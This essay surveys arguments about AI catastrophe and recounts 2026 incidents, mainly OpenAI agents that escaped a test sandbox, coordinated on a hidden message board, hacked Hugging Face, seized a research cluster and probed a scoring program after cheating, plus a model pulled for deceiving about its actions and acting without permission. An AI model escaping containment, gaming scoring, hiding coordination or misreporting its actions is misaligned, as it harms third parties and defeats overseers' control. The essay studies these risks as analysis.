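Some researchers argue that sufficiently capable AI would break all these conditions. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, makes the best-known version of the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work. The argument has roughly five premises:

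1. Developers will eventually run an AI that could overpower humanity if its goals led it to.
2. If its goals do lead it to, nobody will be able to reverse the outcome.
3. Success with weaker systems won't show that this one is safe, because it will have options they never had, and it may behave well only during tests.
4. Developers have no theory good enough to get the system right without trial and error.
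5. They will run it anyway.

Yudkowsky calls running such a system for the first time the "first critical try". He allows that people might solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. To illustrate the fourth premise, he recalls that early neural networks mostly used a function called the sigmoid. Researchers took decades to discover and adopt a simpler one, max(*x*, 0), which works much better. He expects the first dangerous system to be full of ideas as poor as the sigmoid, with no chance to replace them afterwards.

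The third premise concerns distribution shift. A robot that behaves well in a laboratory may not behave well in a kitchen, and an AI that behaves well when it can't seize power may not do so when it can. Engineers can watch the robot in a few kitchens and retrain it, but nobody can safely test the AI by giving it a real chance to seize power.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, makes a related argument about where to direct research. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. He argues that if this process works for AI, we probably survive, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it doesn't. The process could fail if an AI's capabilities jump suddenly or if the AI hides its faults. It could also fail if people train a system to produce results that only look good, as OpenAI partly did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

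Wentworth's argument applies even if trial and error is likely to work. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it works for AI, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it doesn't, with a 50% risk. The total risk is 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%, and about 85% of it comes from the less likely case. This is a good reason to study that case, but the 10% estimate needs separate evidence. Trial and error can also partly work, for example if researchers can reproduce a dangerous problem in a small, harmless model and practise fixing it there.

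Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he grants that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that there may be no "fire alarm" beforehand, and that the first critical try has to go right. He mainly disputes the third premise, because he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures with weaker systems. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional, because nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before going ahead.

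Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the first premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an AI's power depends on the access people give it as well as its abilities, and that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect that a system that carried out orders in a disastrously literal way would fail at minor jobs long before anyone let it run a power grid. They therefore favour resilience over policies that try to stop the technology from spreading. Resilience here means preparing society to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can predict in detail.

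Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how much we can learn about strong systems from weak ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends more on whether people will keep control of what an AI can access. An incident in July 2026 is evidence on both questions.

### How a test reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but during them the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report, begins two months earlier.

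In May, agents in training runs started leaving each other messages in an internal service meant for installing software, and found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team observed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Security staff closed one weakness and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Testing then resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

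By 8 July the agents had built another one. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and by then the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company connected the two events the next day.

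OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It attributed the attack mainly to the agents' efforts to figure out how the test's scoring program worked.

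Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating. But they had read that the scoring program checked how an answer was found, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

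The July incident did not fully meet any of the four conditions. OpenAI noticed the intrusion eight days after it began, and the affected company disclosed it first. Credentials can be replaced, but some agents copied private data into a public collection, and nobody can be sure of recalling it. The 5 July repair removed one route to the internet but did not correct the behaviour, which returned within three days. The harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for test answers, not because a safeguard had limited what they could take.

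This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, since nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face. They could fairly reply that ordinary precautions were missing, because OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. In later tests, running the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

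The incident gives more support to Christiano. A system far too weak to overpower humanity showed a dangerous kind of behaviour, and OpenAI could study that behaviour and change the system's training. But the agents' written reasoning was unusually helpful. Some agents carried on after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. Engineers would learn much less from a model that didn't write out its plans.

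OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The recorded activity therefore contained enough information to raise an alert before the break-in. The replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to improve its monitors.

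Once the agents were inside other companies' systems, they were in effect deployed, even though they had not been released. A rule that applies only when a product is released would have come too late.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused access to one long-running model earlier in the year. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its upcoming model, Astra, had also shown signs of dangerous hacking ability. The company expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Staff must now pause any activity suspected of violating the most important security boundaries if they can't rule out a false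 alarm within 30 minutes.

On 20 September, another model in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network settings. This time the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

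Detection had improved from weeks to minutes, but containment had failed again, only two months after the Hugging Face attack. Faster detection helps when an escaped AI does little harm in its first quarter of an hour, but it would help far less against an AI that needed only one minute to do something irreversible.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the reasons that OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the *Wall Street Journal*: the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

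Researchers found a serious regression here by testing before release, which is evidence that such defects can be caught before customers use a system. The decision was easier than many because customers could keep using the previous model while OpenAI trained another. A company doesn't have that option if its current system is dangerous, or if it discovers the problem only after customers depend on the new version.

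### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the goal as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that explains, with evidence, why a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". Airlines and nuclear plants already use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

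For the technical part of the proposed case, the developer would have to show that training doesn't reward misconduct, that the model can't escape, and that monitoring would catch it if it tried. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure around the case. A colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, and it also pauses if a newly discovered weakness undermines the case.

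Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "in a given operational context." During training, a developer can try to close that context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its frontier models now train without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models try to break out. If those teams made 3,000 independent attempts and all failed, the rule of three would put their success rate below one in 1,000. That bound would apply only to those models, and the model in training may be more capable by next month. OpenAI had also tested and approved the sandbox that failed in July.

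A case would therefore need evidence that monitoring works on kinds of misconduct its designers didn't expect. A separate team could provide this by staging incidents in secret and publishing the share that the monitors catch. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that any list of worrying scenarios and warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about OpenAI's list, although he considers it a large improvement on current practice.

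The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. A developer can't test every situation in an open environment, but it can argue that the system's harm will stay below some limit in any situation, which is how a $50 spending cap works. The limit has to cover the whole fleet as well as each copy. If a million agents share a defect that one event triggers, a cap of $50 each still allows a loss of $50 million in a day. The developer would also have to show that the system can't raise its own cap, which is again a question of containment.

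David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote in October that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He objects to OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, in which it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge, and wants precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

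Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. Investigators could study each plane crash because it didn't harm them or other planes and passengers. Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. If he is right, the precautions used in those industries are worth copying, but AI developers can't count on learning them from disasters.

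OpenAI now proposes that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The first such test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce these requirements. Until someone does, the people judging the safeguards will mostly work for the company that wants to continue development.

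### People who never agreed to take part

Even where repair is possible, somebody has to suffer the failure that prompts it. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a child crossing in front of a school bus hasn't chosen to be exposed to one. Hugging Face didn't volunteer for OpenAI's evaluation either. Medical researchers normally need people's consent before testing a new drug on them, and one might object that a company that releases a robot to find its defects is experimenting on people without their consent.

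The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose a robotaxi fleet would drive a billion miles next year at half the human death rate. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would kill about 11 people over that distance and the robotaxis between five and six. Waiting a year for a better version would therefore mean five or six more deaths, among people who hadn't agreed to the delay. Everyone on the road also accepts some risk from learner drivers without formally consenting to it.

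This is a strong reply when the system is safer, but the developer can't be sure of that before release. Suppose the fleet's death rate will be either half the human rate or twice it. Over the billion miles, the lower rate would save 5.45 lives and the higher rate would cause 10.9 more deaths. Release therefore saves lives on average only if the chance of the lower rate is more than two thirds. The developer can improve its chance of judging this correctly by starting with a small fleet and tracking injuries, which show a difference much sooner than deaths do.

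The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Robotaxis might save passengers in general while endangering children near school buses, and a company can often protect the children without giving up the service. Austin's school district, for example, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours. The argument that delay causes deaths is much weaker here, because restricting the cars for a few hours causes far fewer deaths than delaying the whole fleet for a year.

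It doesn't justify the Hugging Face incident at all, because the agents weren't replacing anything more dangerous. Mowshowitz suggests that some interference with other companies would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did. This rule considers compensation but not consent, though it is reasonable for minor damage to a business. He doesn't extend it to unlimited damage.

Bystanders can't consent individually, so the nearest substitute is a decision by a public body that can hear their objections and impose conditions. A company could also be expected to justify a release by the current version's likely benefits. Lessons from injuries may make the next version safer, but that doesn't benefit the people injured and shouldn't count as a reason for putting them at risk.
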